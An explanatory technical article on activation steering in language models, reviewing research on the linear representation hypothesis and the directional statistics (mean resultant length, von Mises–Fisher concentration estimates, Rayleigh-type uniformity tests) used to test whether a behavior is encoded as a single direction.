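# Statistical tests for whether a model behavior is encoded as a single direction

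## What does it mean for a behavior to be encoded as a single direction?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it. It adds one fixed vector to the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, so that the output shows more or less of some behavior, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. The method assumes that the behavior corresponds to one direction in the space of those numbers. The branch of statistics that deals with directions has methods for estimating how tightly a set of directions clusters, testing whether the set has any preferred direction, and modeling sets with several clusters. These methods seem well suited to checking the assumption behind steering, but how much they can check depends on what the assumption means, and researchers have defined it in several ways.

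### From text to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists using information from earlier tokens and passes them to the next layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from 2023 used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and *d* = 4,096.

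To find a vector for a behavior, researchers compare activations on pairs of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in that behavior. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for myopia, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. A question offers 10 dollars right now or 100 dollars after a week, with waiting as choice A and taking the money as choice B. One copy of the text ends with the answer B, the other with A. The model reads both, and Braun records the activation at the answer letter after layer 13. Subtracting one from the other gives the activation difference:

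Δᵢ = a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)

Here xᵢ is the *i*-th question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior, and yᵢ⁻ is the answer that does not. Pairing them should mostly cancel whatever the model has stored about details that appear in both copies, such as dollars and weeks.

The difference between the two activations in each pair also includes the effect of the answer letter. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) reports that activations in this format always separate by letter, whether or not they also separate by behavior. If B is the myopic answer to one question and A is the myopic answer to the next, the letter enters the two differences with opposite signs, so its effect averages out over a dataset where A and B are the myopic answer equally often.

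The steering vector is the mean of the differences over *n* pairs:

s = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ

An earlier method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise; Braun uses 250. While the model generates text, the steering vector goes into the same layer it came from:

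a → a + λs

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the push, and a negative λ reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, adding their vector for corrigibility (here, consenting to being changed) at λ = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method barely worked for sycophancy. Adding that vector should have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Since any large push may disturb a model, a fair experiment also needs a control, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of matched length.

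### Keeping the direction and dropping the length

The usual measure of whether two vectors agree is cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Braun averages the cosine similarity between each activation difference and the steering vector, and calls the result directional agreement.

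Cosine similarity ignores length, so dividing each difference by its own length doesn't change it. This gives the unit differences uᵢ = Δᵢ/‖Δᵢ‖, which are points on a sphere of radius 1. The statistical tests assess whether the differences agree by looking at how these points are spread over the sphere. The scaling also fits the hypothesis. If myopia is a direction, a pair that expresses it strongly and a pair that expresses it faintly should give a long difference and a short one that point the same way, and the gap in length should not count as disagreement.

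Scaling the differences to unit length discards their lengths, so their average may not point along the steering vector, which long differences influence more. For example, the differences (10, 0) and (0, 1) have a mean of (5, 0.5), which is about 6 degrees off the horizontal axis. After both are scaled to unit length, their mean points at 45 degrees. A test on unit differences therefore examines a slightly different vector from the one used for steering. The distortion is probably mild in Braun's data, which covers 36 behaviors, because the lengths within each dataset have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a single peak.

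Scaling the differences to unit length also discards the information in their length. Braun found that behaviors that were easier to steer had longer differences on average. Scaling also hides a problem with how strongly to steer, because steering adds the same displacement to every activation, while the differences used to compute that displacement varied in length.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows how easily an analysis can conflate a displacement with a pure direction, which are different mathematical objects. Its example is a well-known 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. That study added a mean difference to the activations at full length. It also scaled the same vector to unit length and removed each activation's component along it. The vector's length affects the first intervention but not the second. Both interventions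 worked, and the study used both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues do not dispute either result, but they argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either experiment supports.

Angles also depend on the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but stretching the first coordinate by a factor of ten turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that training does not determine which of these coordinate systems a model uses at its output end, because one can stretch the activations, adjust the word vectors to compensate, and get identical predictions. Yao and colleagues find the same freedom in the query and key vectors that attention uses to match tokens, so cosines measured there are not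 properties of the function the model computes. This freedom in attention does not affect the activations passed from layer to layer, which is where steering data come from. Cosines between those activations are usable, but they still depend on the geometry the researcher chose.

### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model encodes a concept or behavior as a direction in activation space. The strong form covers all the features a network uses, and the weak form covers only some. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Braun considers the strong form almost certainly false for language models if the directions must also be universal and independent of each other. In their survey of steering and related methods, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language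 Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) also find much more support for the weak form.

The strong form still has supporters. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that every activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from one very large stock of "atoms". Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to break activations into such sums, and the theory predicts that features found by a small autoencoder should reappear in larger ones. In the two text-embedding models they tested, about 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. This is decent evidence for stable directions in those models. But even if the theory were entirely right, it would not settle whether a behavior someone wants to steer is a single direction. A behavior that a researcher defines through a questionnaire,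 like sycophancy, could be one atom or a mixture that shifts from question to question.

Park and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, by what one can do with the direction:

- **Subspace.** The differences between matched pairs, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line. In the formal version they also point the same way along it, and only their lengths vary.
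- **Measurement.** A linear function of the activation, called a linear probe, gives the log-odds that the concept is present.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They prove that the three fit together under the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. They also checked the subspace claim on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. For each word pair, they computed the concept's mean direction from all the other pairs and projected the held-out difference onto it. Leaving the pair out matters because a difference that helped form the mean would align with it slightly for that reason alone. For 26 concepts, the matched pairs aligned with the mean direction far better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the concept linking a thing to its parts.

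It would be convenient if this settled the matter for steering, with shared direction, readout and control all coming as a package. But the proofs apply to the last layer, just before the model picks a word, and steering usually works in the middle. What survives in the middle layers is a piece of arithmetic that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, spell out. If the score for a feature is a·v, then adding λv to the activation gives

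(a + λv)·v = a·v + λ‖v‖²

The score rises in proportion to λ for any vector *v*, including a random one, so the rise does not establish what the later layers do with the altered activation.

Probes and steering vectors also transform differently under a change of coordinates. If a matrix *A* transforms the activations, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, while a probe's weights *w* must become (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues note that researchers still compare the two, or use one in place of the other, because a computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers.

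### What a testable claim has to specify

Nobody can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, because its defender can reply that any feature shown not to be linear was not one of them. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only when it specifies one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset.

Changing the feature, dataset, layer or model can change the answer to whether a behavior is encoded as a single direction. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. The dataset matters too. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one. Linear structure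 is often clearest in the middle layers of a network. A result for Llama 2 may not hold for the models people use in 2026.

Their definition has two parts. The first concerns *formation*, or readout. A feature with true value y(x) is linearly represented if some matrix *W* and offset *b* satisfy

E[ loss(W·a(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε

where the average runs over the named dataset and ε is an error tolerance fixed in advance. The second part concerns *use*. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the matching change in output. For the myopia example, a complete claim would name Llama 2 7B Chat, the activation after layer 13 at the answer letter, the choice of the immediate reward, and the question set. It would then say whether it was about reading myopia off the activation or about the model acting on it.

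Readout is the easier of the two to establish, but a linear probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, because the network produced so many varied functions of its input that some weighted sum of them matched each variable.

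The reverse test, predicting the activations from the variables, distinguished this random network from a trained one. The variables accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations, but nearly all of it in a network trained to report the variables with a penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues also check whether the main directions of variation are linear functions of the variables and whether a probe still works under changed conditions. On DINOv3, a pretrained image model, a probe for object positions explained 88% of their variance, while the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations (2% without pretraining). A failed linear probe is not conclusive either, because the probe can fail when a model packs many features into overlapping directions, even though each feature is linear. These experiments used vision models and simulations.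 Kutluozen and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that steering vectors from representations that fail their checks will work on familiar inputs and degrade on new ones.

The readout problem appears in steering data. Braun fitted linear classifiers to 500 positive and 500 negative activations per behavior. For a behavior that steers poorly, the two groups overlapped heavily along the steering vector, but the classifiers still separated them with little or no overlap. This separation is weak evidence that the behavior has a single direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split any 1,000 points in general position, however they are labeled, so a classifier is almost certain to separate the data it was fitted to.

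Tests on unit differences avoid this problem because they do not search for a separating boundary, but they have other limits. Lee and colleagues list only two works that test the hypothesis statistically, and caution that rejecting a null hypothesis, such as that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, provides little evidence about whether the representation is linear.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

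"The behavior is a single direction" can mean at least three things about a set of activation differences:

1. **Common direction.** The unit differences do not cancel out. Their average, over the whole population of possible pairs, is not zero.
2. **One cluster.** The unit differences scatter around that average direction and no other, as they would under the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the standard bell-shaped model for directions.
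3. **Control.** Moving an activation along that direction is enough to make the model show the behavior.

Each would be more useful than the last to someone who wants to steer a model, but none of them implies the next. Two invented examples in two dimensions show this.

Differences can share a common direction without forming one cluster, as the answer letters show. Suppose the behavior contributes 1 to every difference along the horizontal axis, and the letter contributes 1.73 along the vertical axis, upwards when B is the answer showing the behavior and downwards when A is. Half the differences are then (1, 1.73) and half are (1, −1.73). Scaled to unit length, they are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and their average is (0.5, 0). Every difference has a cosine of 0.5 with this common direction, but the differences form two tight bundles, each 60 degrees from the average and 120 degrees from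 the other. One loose cloud could also have an average cosine of 0.5, so that number alone can't distinguish the two cases.

In this example, averaging removes the letter and leaves the steering vector (1, 0), which represents only the behavior. Adding this vector might work well, so control does not strictly require one cluster. But with two clusters, we can't treat the steering vector as a typical difference plus noise.

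Activation differences can form a single cluster even when adding their shared direction does not control the behavior. Relabeling the axes gives an example. The horizontal axis now records which answer is already in the text, and the vertical axis drives which answer the model chooses next. The two copies of each text differ only in the answer already written, so every activation difference is exactly (1, 0), and the differences form the tightest cluster possible. Adding λ(1, 0) changes the model's record of what the text contains but does not change which answer it chooses next.

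Real models are not divided this cleanly, and vectors made from prefilled answers do shift behavior on average. But the concern remains plausible, because these activations are taken when the text already contains the answer, while steering has to act before the model has given one. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of writing the training prompts. In every case, steering raised the average preference for the intended answer, measured as the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, but moved 29–43% of the test examples the opposite way. These are called anti-steerable examples.

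In a given sample, the recorded differences are the only evidence for the first two claims. The control claim is about use, in Lee and colleagues' sense, so no statistic computed from the differences alone can establish it. Testing it requires adding the vector to activations on new inputs and observing what the model does.

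## How is the concentration of a set of directions estimated?

Whether a set of activation differences shares a common direction comes down to the length of one vector, the average of the unit differences:

ū = (1/n) Σ uᵢ

The length of ū is 1 if every uᵢ points the same way and near 0 if the uᵢ cancel. Statisticians call this length the mean resultant length, R̄ = ‖ū‖. Dividing ū by R̄ gives a unit vector μ̂, the mean direction of the sample. Researchers observe R̄, but they want to know ρ, the length of the average over the whole population of possible pairs. The differences have a common direction exactly when ρ is above zero.

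### What R̄ measures

R̄ equals the average cosine between the unit differences and their own mean direction. The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, so

(1/n) Σ uᵢ·μ̂ = ū·μ̂ = ū·ū / R̄ = R̄² / R̄ = R̄

For any other unit vector *v*, the average cosine between the differences and *v* is ū·v = R̄ cos(μ̂, v), which cannot exceed R̄. Braun's directional agreement is the average cosine with the steering vector, so it is at most R̄, and it equals R̄ only when the steering vector points along μ̂. For the differences (10, 0) and (0, 1), R̄ is 0.71 and directional agreement is 0.55.

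A second identity links R̄ to the cosines between pairs of examples. Squaring the length of ū gives

R̄² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ

This double sum has n² terms. In n of them a vector meets itself, and each of those equals 1. The other n(n−1) terms are cosines between different examples. If c̄ is their average, then

R̄² = 1/n + ((n−1)/n) c̄

The term 1/n has nothing to do with agreement, since it appears even when different examples have an average cosine of zero. Solving for c̄ removes it:

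c̄ = (nR̄² − 1) / (n − 1)

This is also an unbiased estimate of ρ², meaning that its average over repeated samples is ρ². For two independent draws, the expected dot product is the dot product of the expected vectors, so E[uᵢ·uⱼ] = E[uᵢ]·E[uⱼ] = ρ². *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution* (Jabbar, Jiang and Popov, 2026) proves this for one family of distributions, but the argument only needs independent draws from the same population. Steering datasets can break that condition. If a question set contains many rewordings of the same few questions, its differences will agree with each other more than differences from new questions would.

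With n = 250, the correction is small for strong agreement and large for weak agreement. An R̄ of 0.50 gives an estimated ρ of 0.497, while an R̄ of 0.10 gives 0.078. If R̄ is below 1/√250, or about 0.063, the estimate of ρ² is negative. A squared length can't be negative, so analysts usually replace the estimate with zero.

*Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) reports R̄ for raw activations across the tokens of 1,000 film reviews in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. R̄ was notably higher in later layers than in earlier ones. It was also higher for reviews rewritten to put the most important words first or last, although the rewriting may have changed more than word order. Raw activations can therefore share a direction even when no behavior is involved, which is one reason to apply R̄ to differences.

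### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

R̄ summarizes a sample without assuming anything about its shape. The concentration parameter κ belongs to a specific model, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which some statisticians call Fisher–von Mises–Langevin. Its density at a unit vector *u* is

f(u; μ, κ) = C_d(κ) exp(κ μ·u)

where μ is the mean direction and κ ≥ 0. The constant C_d(κ) makes the total probability equal 1. Writing ν = d/2 − 1, it is

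C_d(κ) = κ^ν / ((2π)^(ν+1) I_ν(κ))

Here I_ν is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, a standard function with the series

I_ν(κ) = Σₘ (κ/2)^(ν+2m) / (m! Γ(ν+m+1)), m = 0, 1, 2, …

The density depends on *u* only through its cosine with μ, so the distribution is rotationally symmetric around μ, its mean direction. It is uniform over the sphere at κ = 0 and concentrates more tightly around μ as κ grows. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, note that it has the greatest entropy of all densities on the sphere with a given average vector. In that sense, using it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the average.

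If a round Gaussian cloud is centered away from the origin, the points that land at distance exactly 1 from the origin follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution. But unit differences are made by dividing every point by its length, which turns a Gaussian cloud into a projected normal distribution. So even if activation differences were perfectly Gaussian, the unit differences would only roughly follow the von Mises–Fisher distribution.

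### Estimating the mean direction and κ

The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of μ and κ that make the observed sample most probable. The log of the sample's probability density is

ln L = n ln C_d(κ) + κ μ·Σuᵢ = n [ln C_d(κ) + κ R̄ (μ·μ̂)]

For any positive κ, this is largest when μ = μ̂, so the best estimate of the mean direction is the sum of the unit differences, scaled to length 1.

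Setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero gives −(d/dκ) ln C_d(κ) = R̄. Since 1/C_d(κ) is the integral of exp(κ μ·u) over the sphere, the left side is the expected value of μ·u, which is ρ. For this distribution it equals a ratio of two Bessel functions:

A_d(κ) = I_(ν+1)(κ) / I_ν(κ)

The estimate κ̂ solves A_d(κ̂) = R̄. In words, it is the κ at which the population's mean resultant length matches the observed one.

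For a fixed dimension, κ̂ is therefore R̄ on another scale and adds no information. Yusupov and colleagues note that comparing sets of vectors by either number gives similar results. Two tight bundles 120 degrees apart and one loose cloud can both have R̄ = 0.5, and therefore the same κ̂.

No simple formula solves A_d(κ) = R̄, and general root-finding methods run into numerical overflow in high dimensions. Banerjee and colleagues start from a continued fraction, which amounts to the relation

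1/A_d(κ) = d/κ + A_(d+2)(κ)

They replace both Bessel ratios with R̄. This gives 1/R̄ ≈ d/κ + R̄, and so κ ≈ dR̄/(1 − R̄²). They then found by experiment that subtracting R̄³/(1 − R̄²) improves the result:

κ ≈ R̄(d − R̄²) / (1 − R̄²)

At d = 100 and a true κ of 60, this formula gives 60.08. At d = 1,000 and a true κ of 800, it gives 800.13, while an older approximation designed for very large R̄ gives 1,121 and another designed for very small R̄ gives 777.

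In three dimensions the Bessel functions simplify, giving A₃(κ) = coth κ − 1/κ. If R̄ = 0.5, the approximation gives κ = 0.5 × (3 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1.83. Solving coth κ − 1/κ = 0.5 numerically gives 1.80, so the approximation is about 2% too high. Without the correction term, the approximation would give 2.00. A κ of 1.80 describes a loose cluster. The density at the mean direction is about 36 times the density at the opposite point, but 14% of the vectors lie more than 90 degrees from the mean.

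*Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same fit to measure how uncertain a language model is. It samples several answers to one question, converts each into a unit vector with a separate encoder, and uses the fitted concentration of those vectors as the measure.

### Why estimates of κ run high

On average R̄² exceeds ρ² by (1 − ρ²)/n, so the κ̂ that solves A_d(κ̂) = R̄ also tends to be too high. In simulations by Jabbar and colleagues on a circle (d = 2) with a true κ² of 1, the squared maximum-likelihood estimate κ̂² was too high by an average of 40% with 20 observations, 18% with 50 and 8% with 100. Starting from the unbiased estimate of ρ² instead reduced these errors to about 13%, 6% and 3%.

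They also prove that no estimator of κ can be unbiased, whatever the dimension or sample size. Reversing the signs of both μ and κ leaves the density unchanged, so if an estimator's average depends only on κ, that average must be a smooth function of κ², including at zero. An unbiased estimator's average would equal κ, which is the square root of κ² and is not a smooth function of it at zero, where the square root has infinite slope.

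This obstacle does not apply to κ². Jabbar and colleagues write κ² as a series in powers of ρ² and estimate each power by multiplying cosines from non-overlapping pairs of observations. With five terms, their estimator was off by less than 1% on average in the same simulations. But every estimator they tried did poorly with samples of up to 100 observations in 100 dimensions with κ = 1, where ρ is about 0.01.

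For steering data, the estimate of ρ² seems the better number to report because it is unbiased, does not depend on the von Mises–Fisher model, and has the same meaning in any dimension.

### Testing a value of κ

A researcher may want to test a specific value of κ. For example, a behavior may have had concentration κ₀ in one model, and the question is whether a new sample is consistent with that. Let ρ₀ = A_d(κ₀). The standard test uses

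T = n (R̄ − ρ₀)² / σ₀², where σ₀² = 1 − ((d−1)/κ₀) ρ₀ − ρ₀²

Here σ₀² is the variance of the cosine between one draw and the mean direction. Since R̄ is an average of *n* such cosines, T is the square of the number of standard errors between R̄ and ρ₀. If κ = κ₀ and *n* is large, T exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples.

For example, if d = 3, n = 250 and R̄ = 0.5, testing κ₀ = 2 gives ρ₀ = 0.537, σ₀² = 0.174 and T = 2.0, so the sample is consistent with κ = 2. With the same R̄ and 500 observations, T would be 4.0, and the test would reject κ = 2.

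Ley and Verdebout (2014), in *Local powers of optimal one- and multi-sample tests for the concentration*, show that in large samples this test has the best possible worst-case power against values of κ near κ₀, and they give a formula for that power. In the example with 250 observations, if the true κ is 1.8, the test has only about a 26% chance of rejecting κ = 2. A related test checks whether several samples have the same κ, even if their mean directions differ. It could be used to test whether the differences for refusal are more tightly concentrated than those for sycophancy at the same layer.

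These tests take σ₀² from the von Mises–Fisher model, so they can reject a correct value of ρ because the data do not follow that model. Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout replace σ₀² with a variance estimated from the observed cosines in *Tests of concentration for low-dimensional and high-dimensional directional data*. Their test works for any distribution symmetric around its mean direction. In simulations with 50 observations in three to five dimensions, drawn from a symmetric distribution other than von Mises–Fisher, the new test kept its false-rejection rate at the intended 5%, while the standard test did not.

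Both tests fail when the dimension is large relative to the sample. Cutting and colleagues ran them on 100 observations in up to 100 dimensions, and neither kept to the 5% rate. The hypothesis also needs restating, because the distributions for any two fixed values of κ become indistinguishable as the dimension grows. They therefore test a value of ρ, using

Q = (nR̄² − 1 − (n−1)ρ₀²) / S

S² = 2σ₀⁴ + 4nρ₀²σ₀² + 2(1 − σ₀² − ρ₀²)²/d

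The numerator is (n−1) times the difference between the unbiased estimate c̄ and the hypothesized ρ₀². S is the standard deviation the numerator would have if the hypothesis were true. When *n* and *d* are both large, Q approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level when |Q| exceeds 1.96.

In simulations, this test kept its intended error rate on von Mises–Fisher data at moderate to large sample sizes and dimensions, but failed on data from another symmetric distribution. A robust version, which estimates S from the data, worked on that distribution, but only when there were at least as many observations as dimensions. A typical steering dataset has only 250 differences in 4,096 dimensions, so the researcher must either assume the von Mises–Fisher model or use the robust test where nobody has shown that it works. Even the robust test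 assumes that the differences scatter equally on all sides of their mean.

### SAND: a steering vector from the von Mises–Fisher model

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) applies the distribution directly to activation differences. Nguyen and Leng wanted to extend the framework of Park and colleagues, which defines concepts through pairs of single words. The pair "king" and "queen" could stand for gender or for neighboring playing cards, and no pair of words captures truthfulness.

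In their model, a linear map Ψ takes activations into an idealized space where each concept is a unit vector. Activation differences, mapped into this space and scaled to length 1, are draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution with the concept as its mean direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then the normalized sum. Mapping it back to activation space gives a vector that points along

Σ Δᵢ / ‖ΨΔᵢ‖

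The method's name, SAND, stands for "Sum of Activation-base Normalized Difference". It comes in two variants:

- **SAND-e** leaves the space unchanged. Each difference is divided by its ordinary length, so the result is Σuᵢ, which points along μ̂.
- **SAND-w** uses a whitening map, which rescales the space according to how the model's token vectors vary. It divides each difference by ‖CΔᵢ‖, where *C* is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, holding that token's vector minus the average token vector. A difference counts as long if it has large dot products with many of these rows.

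The plain mean, SAND-e and SAND-w are all weighted sums of the same differences Δᵢ, with weights 1, 1/‖Δᵢ‖ and 1/‖CΔᵢ‖. Whitening affects only the weights in SAND-w, because mapping the sum back to the original space undoes its effect on the directions.

The choice of weights matters when a few differences are much longer than the rest. Suppose 249 differences have length 1 and point along one axis, while one has length 100 and points at right angles to it. The plain mean is 22 degrees off the axis, and the normalized sum only 0.2 degrees. But the normalized sum gives a short difference that is mostly noise as much influence as a long, clear one. The plain mean is also a maximum-likelihood estimate, under a different model in which every difference is the same displacement plus Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction. It has a natural length, whereas SAND gives only a direction,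 so the user has to choose how far to move along it.

If the length of a difference is unrelated to its direction, the plain mean and the normalized sum point the same way on average. Nguyen and Leng found that the two were close in practice. They computed directions for truthfulness from six question-answer pairs and for utility (which of two scenarios is more pleasant) from 20 to 1,000 pairs, in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. The directions from the plain mean and both SAND variants were much closer to each other than to the one from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation.

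Nguyen and Leng guess that the plain mean and SAND-e agree because activations occupy a narrow cone, but a narrow cone does not by itself imply anything about the lengths of the differences between activations. Their explanation for why SAND-e and SAND-w agree is better supported. The matrix *C* stretches most directions by similar amounts, so the two sets of weights are nearly proportional.

They then replaced PCA with SAND in an existing method that reads a concept such as truthfulness from activations, and used the resulting directions to answer multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 models, except for RACE, which was tested only on the 7B model. The prompting column gives accuracy when the models were asked the questions directly, with worked examples in the prompt for every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

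| Benchmark | Prompting | PCA | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.2 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| RACE (7B) | 46.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 |

SAND did better than PCA on every benchmark, but mostly by one or two points. The largest gain for a single model, from 62.5% to 71.5% on OpenBookQA with the 70B model, relies on a PCA score from an earlier publication. When Nguyen and Leng reran PCA, it scored 66.4%, which cuts the gain from 9 points to about 5. They left out RACE for the two larger models because they could not reproduce the published PCA scores.

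Nguyen and Leng also tested steering at the last layer of Llama 2 7B, using 15 prompts for which "king" was the likeliest next word. They added a vector of length 10 along each direction. SAND's male-to-female direction raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king", and its lowercase-to-uppercase direction did the same for "King". Its French-to-Spanish direction, which should have affected neither, had little effect. The PCA directions for gender and case had the opposite effects to those intended. That may be partly because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so PCA alone can't determine which end is "female", but this doesn't explain why PCA's French-to-Spanish direction shifted probability toward uppercase.

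Nguyen and Leng assume that the normalized differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, but they do not check the fit or report R̄ or κ. They did not need κ, because it does not affect the estimated direction. Their accuracy and steering experiments compare SAND only with PCA, not with the plain mean. Since the plain mean points in almost the same direction as SAND, it might have done just as well, and SAND's gains over PCA probably come from averaging rather than from the von Mises–Fisher model.

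A basic check of the von Mises–Fisher fit would be easy, because the distribution predicts how much the individual cosines with the mean direction should vary. With d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.3, their standard deviation should be about 0.014, so 95% of them should fall between 0.27 and 0.33. If the cosines in a steering dataset vary much more than that, the distribution does not describe the dataset.

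## What does rejecting uniformity show?

The null hypothesis in a test of uniformity is that the unit differences come from a distribution that covers the sphere evenly. The researcher chooses a statistic, works out how it would vary if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects uniformity when the observed value falls among the most extreme 5%. The test therefore rejects uniformity for about one in 20 samples drawn from a uniform distribution. The power of the test is its chance of rejecting uniformity when the distribution is not uniform.

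Directions that are not uniform may cluster around one point, around both ends of an axis or around a dozen points, or they may avoid part of the sphere. A rejection rules out uniformity but leaves open every such pattern that the chosen statistic can detect, so interpreting it requires knowing which patterns those are.

### The Rayleigh test

The most common test, which goes back to a 1919 paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, rejects uniformity when the mean resultant length R̄ is large. Its statistic is

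ndR̄²

The factors *n* and *d* put R̄² on a standard scale. Under uniformity, the coordinates of uᵢ all have the same distribution, with mean zero. Their squares add up to 1, so each coordinate has variance 1/d. Averaging *n* independent vectors divides the variance by *n*, so each of the *d* coordinates of √(nd) ū has variance 1. The statistic is the sum of their squares. If *d* is fixed and *n* is large, these coordinates behave like independent standard normal variables, so the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, which has mean *d* and variance 2d.

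For example, 250 differences in three dimensions with R̄ = 0.5 give a statistic of 250 × 3 × 0.25 = 187.5. The 5% cutoff is 7.81, so the test rejects uniformity, and it would have done so with an R̄ of just over 0.10.

This argument relies on having many more observations than dimensions, and steering data have the reverse. Paindaveine and Verdebout (2016), in *On high-dimensional sign tests*, show that the test still works. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

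Z = (ndR̄² − d) / √(2d) = (√(2d)/n) Σ uᵢ·uⱼ, summed over pairs i < j

Under uniformity, the cosine between two different vectors has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and any two of these cosines are independent, even if they share a vector. There are n(n−1)/2 of them, so Z has mean 0 and variance (n−1)/n. Paindaveine and Verdebout prove that Z approaches a standard normal distribution when n and d both grow, however fast one grows relative to the other, so the test rejects uniformity at the 5% level when Z exceeds 1.645.

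They also compared this cutoff with the chi-squared one on 100,000 uniform samples for each of many pairs of *n* and *d*, with *d* up to 1,000. The normal cutoff was slightly too low, so the test rejected uniformity too often. The chi-squared cutoff was more accurate except in the smallest samples (*n* = 30). With *d* = 4,096 the choice hardly matters, because the chi-squared cutoff corresponds to Z = 1.66.

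### How little agreement is enough

Z is also a rescaled version of c̄, the average cosine between different examples:

Z = (n−1) √(d/2) c̄

Since c̄ is an unbiased estimate of ρ², the average value of Z over repeated samples is

E[Z] = (n−1) ρ² √(d/2)

This formula holds for any independent draws from one population, although *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2015) gives it for distributions symmetric around a mean direction.

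With *n* = 250 and *d* = 4,096, √(d/2) is 45.25, so E[Z] is about 11,270ρ². This reaches 1.645 when ρ² is 0.000146, or ρ = 0.012. The test rejects uniformity about half the time at that value and about 95% of the time at ρ = 0.017.

A ρ of 0.012 is very weak agreement. It means the average cosine between a difference and the common direction is 0.012, equivalent to an angle of 89.3 degrees. The cosine between a difference and a random direction is typically about 0.016 in size, though it is as often negative as positive. If the differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution with ρ = 0.012, about 22% of them point away from their mean direction.

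The test rejects uniformity when the observed R̄ reaches 0.0644, barely above the value of about 0.0632 that uniform data give. Almost all of that length is noise, so the sample's mean direction μ̂ is a poor estimate of the true one. The cosine between them is roughly ρ/R̄ = 0.19, which puts them about 79 degrees apart. A researcher could reject uniformity at the 5% level and still have a steering vector that points mostly in a random direction.

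Such a small ρ is detectable because cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so chance agreement shrinks as *d* grows. By the same calculation, ρ would have to be about 0.08 to be detectable in three dimensions.

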